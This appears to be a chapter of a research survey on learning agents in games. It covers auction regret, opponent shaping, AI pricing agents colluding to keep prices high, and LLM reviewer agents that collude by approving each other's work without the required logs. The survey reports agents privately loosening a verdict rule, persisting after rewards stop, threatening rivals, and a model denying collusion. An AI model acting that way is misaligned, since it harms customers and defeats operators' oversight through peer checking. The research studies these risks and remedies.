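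However, a game may have many coarse correlated equilibria, some of them bad for the operator. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives an example with two bidders who each value an item at 1. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. In a Nash equilibrium, both bid close to 1 and the seller gets nearly everything. But suppose they both bid 0 in a quarter of auctions, 0.46 in another quarter, 0.64 in another and 0.73 in the rest, with ties broken at random. The seller then gets 0.46 on average, less than half its Nash equilibrium revenue, and each bidder gains 0.27. A bidder that always bid 0.47 would win half the auctions and gain 0.265. One that always bid 0.74 would win every auction and gain 0.26. No fixed bid gains more than 0.27, so neither bidder has any regret.

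Two programs could end up there if each follows this schedule of bids for as long as the other does, and switches to ordinary learning if the other stops. Standard programs are less likely to do so, because most of them rarely choose an action that has clearly done worse than another so far. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two such programs settle down, neither keeps using an action when another is never worse and sometimes better against what its opponent actually plays. This rules out the example for these programs, because a bid of 0.01 is never worse there than a bid of 0 and wins outright whenever the other program bids 0. Knowing how agents learn can therefore narrow the prediction a great deal.

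### Programs that bid for their users

Kolumbus and Nisan studied auctions in which people tell a program what an item is worth to them and let it bid many times on their behalf. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the other bid, bidding one's true value is best. If one user's value is 1 and the other's is 0.5, honest bids would set the price at 0.5. When two programs using multiplicative weights played this auction, the higher-value user's program won almost every time but paid only about 0.27.

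The price is low because the losing program stops learning. At first, both programs bid at random, up to the value their user entered. The first program soon learns that bids above 0.5 always win, and it stops making lower ones. From then on, the second program earns nothing, whatever it bids. Since all its bids do equally well, their weights stop changing, and it keeps bidding anywhere between 0 and 0.5. The average is 0.27 rather than 0.25 because its few early wins came mostly from higher bids. Bidding 0.5 is still the second program's best strategy in theory, but its results no longer favor that bid over lower ones.

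This gives users a reason to lie to their own programs. A user who values the item at 0.4 and competes with one who values it at 0.5 always loses by entering the true value. If that user enters a value of 1 instead, the program always wins at an average price of about 0.27, for an average gain of about 0.13 per auction. The item then goes to the person who values it less.

Larger exaggerations work even better, because the program makes fewer low bids at the start and its rival learns less. The price falls toward half of what the rival's user entered, so exaggerating is profitable if the rival's user entered less than twice the exaggerating user's true value. The losing user gets nothing whichever losing value they enter, so they have no particular reason to choose one over another. Because the price depends on that choice, Kolumbus and Nisan could not predict the seller's revenue.

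In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the programs do keep learning. The first program can lower its bid to pay less, but if it goes below 0.5, the second program starts to win and learns to bid higher, so the first has to raise its bid again. In the simulations, the price settled close to 0.5, which is what honest bids would produce in a second-price auction. A user's report now affects whether the program wins, but the rival's value sets the price. The user with a value of 0.4 could win by reporting 1, but would pay 0.5 and lose 0.1 each time, so it is best to report truthfully.

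So with these programs, users should tell the truth in a first-price auction but lie in a second-price auction, even though the second-price auction is known for rewarding honesty. The proof that honesty is best in a second-price auction is still correct, but it applies to whoever places the bids. The users are playing a different game, in which they choose what to tell a program. Anyone who claims that a mechanism is incentive compatible therefore has to specify who the players are and how they choose.

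The result also depends on which programs are bidding and how they start learning. The theorem for first-price auctions covers two programs of the standard kind and assumes that their bids settle down. In second-price auctions, earlier research found that programs learn to bid honestly if they all start with a long enough period of random bids. A platform that controls the programs might therefore be able to encourage honest bidding by requiring such a period.

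Selling two advertising slots instead of one item brings back the incentive to lie, even when winners pay their own bids. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, both users have the same value and the lower slot gets half as many clicks. Either user does best by exaggerating as much as possible while the other enters about 54 percent of the true value. The users then keep 89 percent of what the slots are worth to them, up from 69 percent when both are honest. If both exaggerate, both lose money.

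Side payments can reduce the seller's revenue further, even to zero. According to *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024), the user with the highest value can have their program pay the others a small amount for bidding zero. A losing program otherwise earns nothing, so it learns to bid zero even when paid only 0.01 per auction.

### Agents that shape each other's learning

A user who enters a false value is influencing what the rival's program learns. An agent can do the same thing itself, which is called opponent shaping. The game below adapts an example from Kolumbus and Nisan to software. Each cell gives the coder's payoff, then the reviewer's:

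| | Reviewer inspects | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder tests** | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Coder skips tests** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

The coder does better by skipping the tests, whatever the reviewer does. If both are ordinary learners, the coder will learn to skip the tests and the reviewer will learn to inspect, leaving the coder with 2 and the reviewer with 1. But if the coder tests 60 percent of the time, the reviewer does better by accepting and will learn to do so. The coder then averages $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 4 = 3.4$. A user who told the coder's program that testing before an inspection was worth 5 instead of 1 would get part of this gain, averaging 3.

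The coder's regret is now 0.6 per round, because skipping every time would have earned 4 against a reviewer that always accepts. An agent that minimizes regret would start skipping more, and the reviewer would soon go back to inspecting. The better outcome lasts because the coder takes into account what the reviewer would learn next, although the outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium or even a coarse correlated equilibrium. Shaping can therefore make more outcomes stable, and low regret isn't always a sign of good play.

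An early method called LOLA, for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", builds this foresight into an agent's training. Let $x$ be the chance that the coder tests and $y$ the chance that the reviewer accepts. The coder's average payoff is $2 - x + 2y$, so an ordinary learner lowers $x$. The reviewer gains $2x - 1$ for each unit by which it raises $y$, so its next learning step changes $y$ by $\eta(2x - 1)$, where $\eta$ is its learning rate. A coder that looks one step ahead maximizes

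$$2 - x + 2\left[y + \eta(2x - 1)\right],$$

which rises with $x$ if $\eta$ is above 1/4. If the reviewer learns more slowly, the coder has to look further ahead. At a rate of 0.01, it needs to look more than 25 steps ahead before testing seems worthwhile.

In this example, shaping also leaves the reviewer better off, with an average of 2.4 points instead of 1. But shaping can hurt the other side. For example, the checker in an earlier section is shaping the operator's learning when it refuses an offer of 3 points in the hope of getting 5 later. If both sides try to shape each other, both may lose, like two users who both exaggerate in the auction for advertising slots.

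### Agents that read each other's code

Shaping takes many rounds, but agents that can read each other's code may need only one. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Suppose each player submits a program that can read the other's text before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get −1. A player that switches to any other program faces a defector and gets −2 at best, so neither gains by switching. Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium in 2004.

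Many other outcomes become stable in the same way, including unfair ones. The first player's program could defect a quarter of the time at random, and threaten to always defect unless the second player submits a particular program that always cooperates. The players then average −0.75 and −1.5. The second player does worse than under full cooperation, but would get −2 at best by submitting any other program. In general, if the programs' random choices are independent, they can support any result that gives each player at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. A designer therefore can't predict from the payoffs alone which of these results will occur.

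Requiring identical programs is also fragile, since a single extra space would turn cooperation into defection. A program can avoid this problem by cooperating outright 5 percent of the time and otherwise running the other program to see how it would respond, then copying its choice. Two such programs always cooperate, even if their wording differs. A program that always defects against one of them gets an average payoff of only −1.9.

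AISI suggests that AI agents might make credible commitments by sharing some of their code or written reasoning. It adds that the usual equilibrium concepts may be too narrow for agents that can commit. This ability can help or harm an operator, because agents can bind themselves to skip their share as well as to do it.

### What carries over to language models

The hardness results apply to language models as they do to any other program, because they concern the problem, not the method used to solve it. Regret also means the same thing for a language model, and an operator that keeps records and knows what each alternative would have earned can calculate it. But regret is guaranteed to shrink only under particular learning rules, and a model that only reads its past results in its prompt isn't following one of them.

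Language models adapt in several ways at once. During a task, they respond to the messages and results in their context. They may keep notes for later tasks, an operator or another program may rewrite their prompts, and developers may train them further. Adaptation within a task may involve only a few rounds, too few for even multiplicative weights to guarantee much.

A model can also start with knowledge that a simple learning program has to acquire. If its training text said that honesty is best in a second-price auction, it may bid its true value from the first round. The price in Kolumbus and Nisan's example would then be 0.5, and users would have no reason to exaggerate. This is a guess, but an operator can test it by entering several values and comparing what the user gains from each.

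Experiments on language models give some reason to doubt predictions based only on payoffs. In Malenfant's game, Opus mostly queried and Fable mostly didn't, though both faced the same payoffs. Models that revised their prompts sometimes learned a shortcut that wasn't part of the intended game.

Hao and colleagues propose LLM-Nash, a framework in which each agent's strategy is the prompt it chooses to guide its reasoning. An equilibrium is a set of prompts, one per agent, where no agent gains by changing only its own. It can differ from the Nash equilibrium of the underlying game because a model may not find the best action under any of the available prompts. An analyst using the framework would still have to decide which prompts to include.

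Hao and colleagues report that SPIRAL, which trains language models by having them play games against each other, improved the models' play and general problem solving. But SPIRAL uses two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. These are the easiest case for a theory of learning, because low regret on both sides leads average play toward a Nash equilibrium. Most teams of agents have partly shared goals and several equilibria. MARSHAL, a similar method, also trains models on cooperative games, but better scores on those games don't show which equilibrium a team would reach in a new task.

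The evidence is thinner for shaping and program equilibrium. The worked examples of shaping assume that one agent knows how the other learns, which is hard to establish for a model that adapts through its context, its notes and its training. Program equilibrium assumes that a program's text determines what it will do. A language model's behavior depends on its weights as well as its prompt, and the weights are billions of numbers, too many for another agent to read through. Copies of the same model might predict each other without reading each other's prompts or weights, but small differences in their prompts or histories could lead them to act differently.

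## Collusion between agents that set prices

When two shops sell similar goods and each uses an agent to set its price every day, customers benefit if the agents compete, but both shops earn more if both prices stay high. Collusion of this kind benefits the operators and harms outsiders, so the operators have little reason to look for it. The agents can collude without exchanging messages. If one agent undercuts its rival today, the rival may cut its own price tomorrow, and that risk alone can be enough to keep prices high.

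### When high prices hold

Suppose each of two sellers earns 10 points per round when both charge a high price. A seller that undercuts the other earns 18 in that round. The other then lowers its price for good, and each earns 6 per round from then on. Let $\delta$ be the weight a seller gives to the next round's earnings relative to this round's. Keeping the high price is at least as good as undercutting if

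$$\frac{10}{1-\delta} \ge 18 + \frac{6\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ gives $10 \ge 18 - 12\delta$, so the sellers can sustain high prices if $\delta$ is at least 2/3. With $\delta = 0.9$, keeping the high price is worth 100 points and undercutting is worth 72. With $\delta = 0.5$, keeping the high price is worth 20 points and undercutting is worth 24. The weight $\delta$ also reflects how likely the sellers are to meet again, since earnings in a round that may never happen count for less.

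The punishment can be temporary. If low prices last for three rounds, the undercutter gains 8 points at once and then loses 4 in each of those rounds, which deters undercutting if $\delta$ is at least about 0.81. Two rounds of low prices can at most cancel the gain.

Charging the low price in every round is also an equilibrium, no matter how much the sellers care about the future. The calculation therefore shows that high prices are possible, but not that agents will find them.

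### Sellers that learn by trial and error

The founding experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two simulated sellers make similar products at a cost of 1 per unit. If they charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first one sells

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}.$$

The cheaper seller sells more but doesn't win every customer, and some customers buy nothing when both prices are high. If the sellers competed only once, they would both charge about 1.47 in equilibrium. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge about 1.92.

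Each seller used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program chooses among 15 prices and remembers only what both sellers charged in the last round, so it can find itself in 225 situations. For each situation $s$ and price $a$, a table holds an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of long-run profit. After every round, the program updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

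Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. In the main experiment, $\alpha$ was 0.15 and $\delta$ was 0.95. If an entry is 5, the seller earns 0.3, and the best entry for the new situation is 6, the entry becomes $0.85 \times 5 + 0.15 \times (0.3 + 5.7) = 5.15$. The program contains no reference to collusion. It starts by charging random prices and gradually shifts to the price with the highest entry.

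To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues compared the average profit $\bar\pi$ with the equilibrium profit $\pi^N$ of a single meeting and the monopoly profit $\pi^M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}.$$

This profit gain averaged 85 percent over 1,000 sessions. In the earlier example, where competition yields 6 points per round and full collusion yields 10, that would mean earning 9.4. The gain stayed between 70 and 90 percent across a wide range of learning and exploration rates.

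Sellers that gave little weight to future profits were much worse at keeping prices high, as the theory predicts. With $\delta = 0.35$, the profit gain was only 16 percent. Sellers with no memory of past prices gained little more than the 12 percent or so that can arise simply because the exact competitive price isn't among the 15 options.

Calvano and colleagues then tested whether the programs would punish undercutting. Once prices had settled, they forced one program to undercut for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its own price. For example, it typically cut a price of 1.78 by 13 percent, to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The undercut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases and typically lowered the undercutter's long-run profit by 3 to 4 percent.

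### Punishment or poor learning?

One objection is that the programs learned far too slowly to matter. With mid-range learning and exploration rates, they took about 850,000 rounds to settle, or 97 years for a shop that changes its price hourly. Calvano and colleagues deliberately used slow learners to show that collusion was possible. They report that prices start to rise much earlier, but leave open how long it would take in practice. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) adds that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning for pricing, and cites work in which Q-learners that kept exploring enough did not collude.

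Another objection is that a clever rival could exploit such a program. Calvano and colleagues replied that trained programs leave little to exploit. In the main experiment, both programs ended up playing their best response in about half of the sessions, and the programs gave up only 0.2 percent of their payoff on average.

A recent audit casts doubt on both this reply and the idea that the programs punish each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market and then switched learning off. When they forced a seller to undercut its rival for one round, the result was much the same as before, and the undercut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. But when they forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival also cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. A seller trying to protect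 a high price has no obvious reason to punish a rival for raising its own.

In 914 pairs, all 225 situations led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices. The return to high prices after an undercut therefore does not show that the programs respond specifically to undercutting, because prices would return after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had seen the same pattern and took it to mean that the programs had learned to restart cooperation. They also noted that after a small undercut, both programs then charged even less, which is hard to explain if prices simply drift back.

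A more telling test checks whether a seller can profit from undercutting if it plans ahead. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each seller's best possible strategy against its partner's fixed one, and found that switching to it would raise the seller's long-run profit by 17.5 percent on average. The forced undercut did not reveal this because the undercutter went straight back to its old strategy. Suppose that in the earlier example this leads to three rounds of low prices, so the seller gains 8 points and loses 12. If the seller could end the low prices after one round by setting a different series of prices, it would lose only 4 points and gain 4 overall. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier figure of 0.2 percent has the same limitation, since it seems to cover only one-step changes. In five pairs trained until they met Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the possible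 gain was 10.4 percent.

Most of the sellers also failed to recognize a real threat of punishment. Against a scripted rival that cooperated until undercut and then charged the low price forever, 77 percent of them undercut within four rounds. They seem to keep prices high with their usual partner because they stopped exploring before they found anything better. Once their strategies were fixed, the sellers could keep prices high only with the partner they had trained with. When they were matched with sellers from other pairs, the average price fell from 67 to 13 percent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels.

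Other work also finds both kinds of high price. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learners can settle on high prices without punishment under some conditions, and on strategies that punish undercutting under others. *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes a similar split among simulated trading agents studied by Dou, Goldstein and a colleague. In one model, the agents traded cautiously until a large price swing set off aggressive trading, which works like a threat. In the other, they abandoned any risky strategy that had once gone badly, even when it would have been more profitable. Both groups traded less aggressively than competitors would and earned more as a result.

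Customers pay the same high price either way, but the cause affects what a regulator can do about it. A ban on threats would not affect sellers that make none, but those sellers might discover that undercutting is profitable if they explored more.

### Sellers built on language models

Language models are already trained, so they don't need 850,000 rounds of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself in the previous round. The researchers prompted each agent to maximize long-run profit, without suggesting collusion or mentioning that the rival was also a language model. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

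Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that a manager might write without intending collusion. One told the agent to explore different strategies but avoid anything that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged riskier experiments and included the fact that charging less than the competitor usually means selling more. Both prompts, run 21 times each, led to prices above the competitive level. The prompt about profitability led to higher prices, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge, and to profits close to a monopoly's. With the prompt about selling more, the average price was 1.69, and the profit gain on Calvano and colleagues' measure works out to about 55 percent. Agents with the first prompt also said, when asked, that undercutting sells more, so a difference in knowledge doesn't explain the difference in prices.

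One reason may be that the agents were avoiding price wars, which those with the profitability prompt wrote about more often in their plans. To test whether such writing affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes, and let it choose again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, or about 5 percent of a monopolist's markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. Since the notes were erased in both cases, the content of the sentences must have caused the difference. But the effect is small compared with how far prices were above the competitive level, so avoiding price wars is probably only part of the explanation.

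Fish and colleagues also told agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit. Putting less weight on the future should make collusion harder, but the average price was 1.685, almost the same as without this instruction. But the instruction didn't give an exact weight, and a seller with $\delta = 0.9$ also prefers earlier profit. The agents given this instruction even wrote about price wars more often, perhaps because the prompt mentioned the future.

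The latest version of the study repeats the test of the profitability prompt with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The average price was 1.79, and the profit gain works out at 43 percent. GPT-5.2 is much more capable than GPT-4 and still charged well above the competitive price, though its profits were not as close to the monopoly level as GPT-4's. A related study by the same group found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models. Asking a model about its intentions is no safeguard, since ChatGPT's answer was no when Fish and colleagues asked whether its pricing advice would lead to collusion.

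Agents that can talk reach agreements faster. In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents bought the same product at a wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximize its own profit. Agents with a private channel began coordinating in the first round and agreed on minimum prices by the third. One of them warned that a price war would destroy everyone's margin and offered to coordinate who would serve which customers. Agents without a channel used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching alone doesn't prove it, because sellers with equal costs would also charge equal prices if they competed. The test is how far the shared price is above the wholesale price of 10.

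*Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, a survey by Ghaemi, puts prices in the experiments by Fish and colleagues and by Keppo and colleagues at 15 to 25 percent above the competitive level. There is also some evidence that collusion becomes fragile as the number of sellers grows. The survey reports that coordination without communication is very stable between two sellers, sometimes breaks down among three or four, and is hard to sustain among five or more. Communication may compensate for this. In auction experiments that the survey describes, agents with a chat channel acted much more like a human cartel than the Q-learners did. They took turns winning, watched for cheating, and punished it by bidding competitively for a while.

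Training also affects whether agents collude. Anderson reports that the Claude models that formed cartels in Vending Bench Arena also threatened rivals. This behavior disappeared when Anthropic left out both the business training and the training to resist hostile agents, so the result doesn't show which one was responsible. It suggests that telling agents to make money isn't enough to produce a cartel, and that a developer can make cartels more likely while trying to make agents harder to cheat.

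### Evidence from real markets

Pricing software is common. A study cited by Calvano and colleagues found that more than a third of vendors in a sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon products used it in 2015. Fish and colleagues report that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted pricing tools that use generative AI. They also cite Adams and colleagues (2026), who found that the share of pricing jobs that involve AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing.

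Collusion would make markups grow faster, but faster growth has other possible explanations. Software may help a firm work out what its customers are willing to pay, which raises markups even if the firm has no rivals. Firms whose markups were already growing may also be more likely to buy the software. It would be better to compare markets where one seller adopts an algorithm with markets where all sellers do, because algorithms could collude with each other only in the second group.

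Even good price data can't show how the sellers keep prices high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that market records contain only the prices agents charged, not how they would have responded to an undercut. If no seller ever undercuts, a disciplined cartel and two agents that learned poorly may produce records that look the same. An investigator with copies of the agents could run the forced-undercut test and calculate the best response to each agent, but the firms would have to provide those copies.

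### What counts as collusion

These cases are hard to classify because there are several definitions of collusion. The economist Joseph Harrington says sellers collude when they use strategies that reward high prices and punish departures from them. American antitrust law has required an agreement, usually in the form of communication. Fish and colleagues use a broader definition, which covers any price above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without being designed to.

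*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that high prices can last without threats even when no seller is failing to maximize its profit. This contradicts the usual argument for Harrington's definition, which is that high prices can last only if there are threats or some seller is failing to maximize its profit. In the paper's model, one seller deploys a learning program whose regret (its shortfall against the best fixed price) shrinks toward zero. A second seller then chooses a pricing policy that takes this program into account.

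For example, suppose a learning program and a second seller offer goods that cost nothing to make, customers buy from the cheaper seller at any price up to 1, and prices move in steps of 0.01. Competition would push the price close to zero. But suppose the second seller charges 0.49 or 1 at random, with equal probability, and never reacts to anything. The learning program can charge 0.48 and always make the sale, earning 0.48, or charge 0.99 and make the sale half the time, earning 0.495 on average. It therefore learns to charge 0.99. The second seller then makes the sale whenever it charges 0.49, so it earns 0.245 on average, and customers pay an average of 0.74.

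The second seller could earn more for a while by always charging 0.98, but the learning program would soon undercut it. Over time, the second seller does better by leaving its rival some profitable sales at a high price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that, for a slightly stricter kind of learning program, the second seller can choose its random prices so that neither side gains by switching to any other program. The result is a Nash equilibrium with high prices and no threats. Their theorems guarantee only a small share of the monopoly price, but their calculations suggest that customers pay at least about 74 percent of it.

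A test of intent and a test of outcomes therefore give different results for this market. The sellers have made no agreement and threaten nobody, yet customers pay far more than they would under competition. The results can also differ in the opposite way, when agents agree on a minimum price but don't keep to it. A test of intent has a further problem when applied to language models. The managers in Fish and colleagues' experiment would have given an innocent instruction and received a statement from the model that it doesn't collude. Goldstein, one of the researchers behind the trading study, told Rogelberg that looking for communication is clearly the wrong approach to algorithms.

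An outcome test requires knowing the competitive price. In a simulation, a researcher can calculate it from the demand formula. This is harder in a real market, where a high price may reflect high costs or a product that customers particularly like. A regulator that misjudged either could punish a seller for doing well.

### Rules and instructions

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares this with enforced rules in a market from an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues. Two firms make the same two products, and each firm can make one of them more cheaply than its rival. The firms choose how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as its total quantity rises. They can collude by dividing the market, with each leaving one product to the other. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, firms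 run by older GPT models did this in all ten runs with these costs.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each with a copy of itself and with each of the others. The six combinations had 90 runs in total under each of three regimes. In the first, the agents maximized profit. In the second, their prompts also banned collusion and market division. In the third, a separate program monitored the firms' output each round and could issue warnings, fine a firm 35 to 100 percent of a round's profit, or suspend it from the market. Firms could earn credits toward lower fines by returning to competitive behavior.

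Some specialization is normal when firms have different costs, so the score for collusion, from 0 to 4, measures how far the division of the market went beyond the competitive equilibrium:

| | Average score | Runs with severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No rules** | 3.10 | 50.0% | 79,829 |
| **Written ban** | 3.02 | 44.4% | 76,711 |
| **Enforced rules** | 1.82 | 5.6% | 66,815 |

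The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents scored higher with it than without it. Enforced rules lowered the score in all six combinations. The reasoning behind them is a simple condition for deterrence,

$$pS \ge \pi_C - \pi_N,$$

where $p$ is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, $S$ is the size of the penalty, and the right side is the extra profit per round from colluding. In the earlier example, collusion brings each seller 4 extra points per round. If the rules catch it a quarter of the time, the penalty has to be at least 16 points. An agent that cares only about profit will then compete, whatever weight it gives to the future.

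The study is less conclusive about whether customers were better off. The enforcement program checked for high concentration and specialization, the same two things the collusion score measured. Agents could have learned to stay below the thresholds while still producing too little of both products. Total profit fell by 16 percent, which suggests more competition, but the 427 fines may account for part of the fall. The agents in this market also had no private channel, and having one might have helped them find a way around the rules.

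A ban might work better if the agents were more inclined to follow it. Wording does affect prices, as Fish and colleagues found with their two prompts, but even the prompt that encouraged undercutting left prices well above the competitive level. An operator who wants competitive behavior would therefore have to measure the prices an instruction produces before relying on it.

### More sellers, or different ones

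In theory, collusion is harder with more sellers, because each one gains more by undercutting and loses less in every later round. Suppose the sellers in the first example share a total of 20 points per round at the high price and 12 at the low price, and an undercutter still earns 18. Undercutting then gains a seller 8 points with two sellers and 13 with four, and the loss in each later round is 4 points with two and 2 with four. For collusion to hold, the weight on the next round has to be at least 0.67 with two sellers, 0.81 with three and 0.87 with four.

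Calvano and colleagues found a decline of this kind, with profit gains of 85 percent for two Q-learners, 64 percent for three and 56 percent for four. Poorer learning may explain part of the decline, because each seller's table grows from 3,375 entries with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and over 750,000 with four. When three sellers had more time to explore, their gain rose to about 75 percent. Adding sellers helps customers, but three or four are not enough to restore competition. Anthropic's game suggests that agents with a private channel can agree on prices even in larger groups.

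Making the sellers different has helped less. When one Q-learner's costs were a quarter of the other's, the profit gain was still 71 percent. Language models with different prompts, or with products of different quality, also kept prices above the competitive level. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market without rules, firms run by different models had an average collusion score of 3.22, compared with 2.98 for firms run by the same model. The difference is small and could be due to chance, but there is no sign that buying models from different developers protects customers.

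### Requiring sellers to have low regret

A regulator could instead set a standard for how sellers' pricing programs learn. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if two sellers both use common low-regret programs, such as multiplicative weights, prices fall to the competitive level in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. They warn that this may not hold in more complex markets. Requiring low regret of only one seller isn't enough, because the learning program in the example above had low regret and customers still paid 0.74.

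Measuring regret can also test whether sellers already in the market are colluding. In the first example, a colluding seller earns 10 points per round. It would have earned 18 by undercutting its rival's actual prices every time, so its regret is 8 per round. A seller in a competitive market has little or no regret. The test doesn't require evidence of messages, threats or intent.

Ordinary regret is too weak for this purpose because agents with no ordinary regret can still keep prices away from the competitive level, as the two bidders did in the auction described earlier. Hartline and colleagues, and separately Chassang and Ortner, therefore proposed auditing swap regret. This measures how much more a seller would have earned by replacing one of its prices with another every time it used that price, for example by charging 0.90 whenever it charged 0.99. In a market with two sellers, if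 swap regret shrinks to zero for both, the average price approaches the competitive level.

The audit has to cover both sellers. In the example with random prices, the learning program passes, but the other seller has a regret of about 0.74 per round, because it earned 0.245 per round and could have earned 0.98 by always charging 0.98. A regulator that audited only the learning program, perhaps because it looks more like AI, would miss the seller whose policy keeps the price high.

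A seller can fail an audit without trying to collude. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's sellers would probably fail because they never learned how profitable undercutting was. The seller's intent makes no difference to customers, but it may matter for deciding on a penalty, and retraining such an agent might be a better response than a fine. The auditor also has to estimate what a seller would have earned at prices it never charged. Suppose a colluding seller earned 10 points and would have earned 18 by undercutting. If the auditor estimates 11 instead of 18, the seller's regret appears to be 1 point instead of 8, which could easily pass for ordinary error.

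## Collusion between agents that check each other's work

When selling agents collude, their operators gain at customers' expense. When agents on the same team collude, they can hurt their own operator, especially if it relies on them to check each other's work. A reviewer can save effort by approving everything, and its approvals look the same as those given after an hour of reading.

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied this kind of collusion in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*. Two agents play ten episodes and remember all of them. In each episode, each agent does its own task, such as deciding whether some code has a bug, and then accepts or rejects the other's answer. The rule lets an agent accept only if it has received the complete log of the other's tool calls. But as Luo, Fu and colleagues explain in *PROVE* (2026), a log typically has 3,000 to 17,000 characters,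 and the agents can send each other only about 1,000. The log never fits, so an agent can obey the rule only by rejecting.

### Why breaking the rule pays

The reward ignores the rule. Both agents get 10 points for each verdict that matches the truth, whether or not the reviewer saw the log. In tests by Luo and colleagues, agents did 87 percent of their tasks correctly. If $p$ is the chance that the other agent's work is correct, the average reward from a verdict is

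$$\text{accept: } 10p = 8.7, \qquad \text{reject: } 10(1-p) = 1.3.$$

An agent that obeys gives up 7.4 points per verdict and sees its verdict marked wrong after most rejections. The incentive to disobey grows as agents improve. If they did 95 percent of their tasks correctly, accepting would earn 9.5 points and rejecting 0.5.

This gain doesn't depend on what the other agent does. Neither agent gains by going back to the rule, so the arrangement needs no threats or promises. A cartel needs something to keep prices high, because a seller can profit by undercutting its partner. The only thing discouraging the agents' arrangement is the prompt's instruction to maximize their reward "while complying with the current verdict policy."

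Across ten models, both agents accepted without the log at least once in 93.6 percent of runs. Some pairs openly agreed to do so in their messages, while in others one agent privately relaxed the rule after learning that its rejections had been wrong. In the runs that Shi and colleagues released, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote themselves a note loosening the rule before they first accepted without the log. Agents that had been rejecting accepted next time in 63.8 percent of cases after such a note, compared with 11.4 percent after other notes. The notes may not have caused the change, since an agent about to accept is also more likely to write one.

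More capable models were no safer. On ten of the task sequences, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of tasks correct, at 91.5 percent, but its pairs accepted each other's work without the log in 82 percent of episodes. This acceptance rate ranged from 14 percent for Gemma 4 31B to 85 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash across the ten models.

### What keeps it going

An operator that discovers such a pair might stop the reward, fine the agents or replace one of them. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested all three on pairs that were already colluding. The experiment used Shi and colleagues' game with an even narrower channel. Each pair consisted of two copies of one model, which was GPT-6-Luna, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Cahyono saved each pair's history the second time both agents accepted, then resumed the same history several times with one thing changed. There were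 45 histories, 15 per model, and 1,325 runs. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None, reward continues** | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| **Reward stops without notice** | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| **Reward stops with notice** | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| **Unexplained 10-point penalty** | 66 | 100 | 98 |
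| **Same penalty with an audit message** | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| **One agent replaced, reward continues** | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| **One agent replaced, reward stops** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reward stops, both memories wiped** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs that had never received a reward didn't collude in any of 450 episodes, so the reward was needed to start the collusion. Once pairs had started colluding, most continued without the reward. Some agents noted in their private reasoning that the reward had ended and accepted anyway.

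The penalty applied to every acceptance without the log. If 87 percent of the work is correct, the penalty makes accepting worth −1.3 points on average, while rejecting is still worth 1.3. The incentive therefore favored following the rule, but only GPT-6-Luna clearly changed its behavior, and only when a message named the violation. The agents had only four episodes to adjust, so some might eventually have learned from the unexplained penalty.

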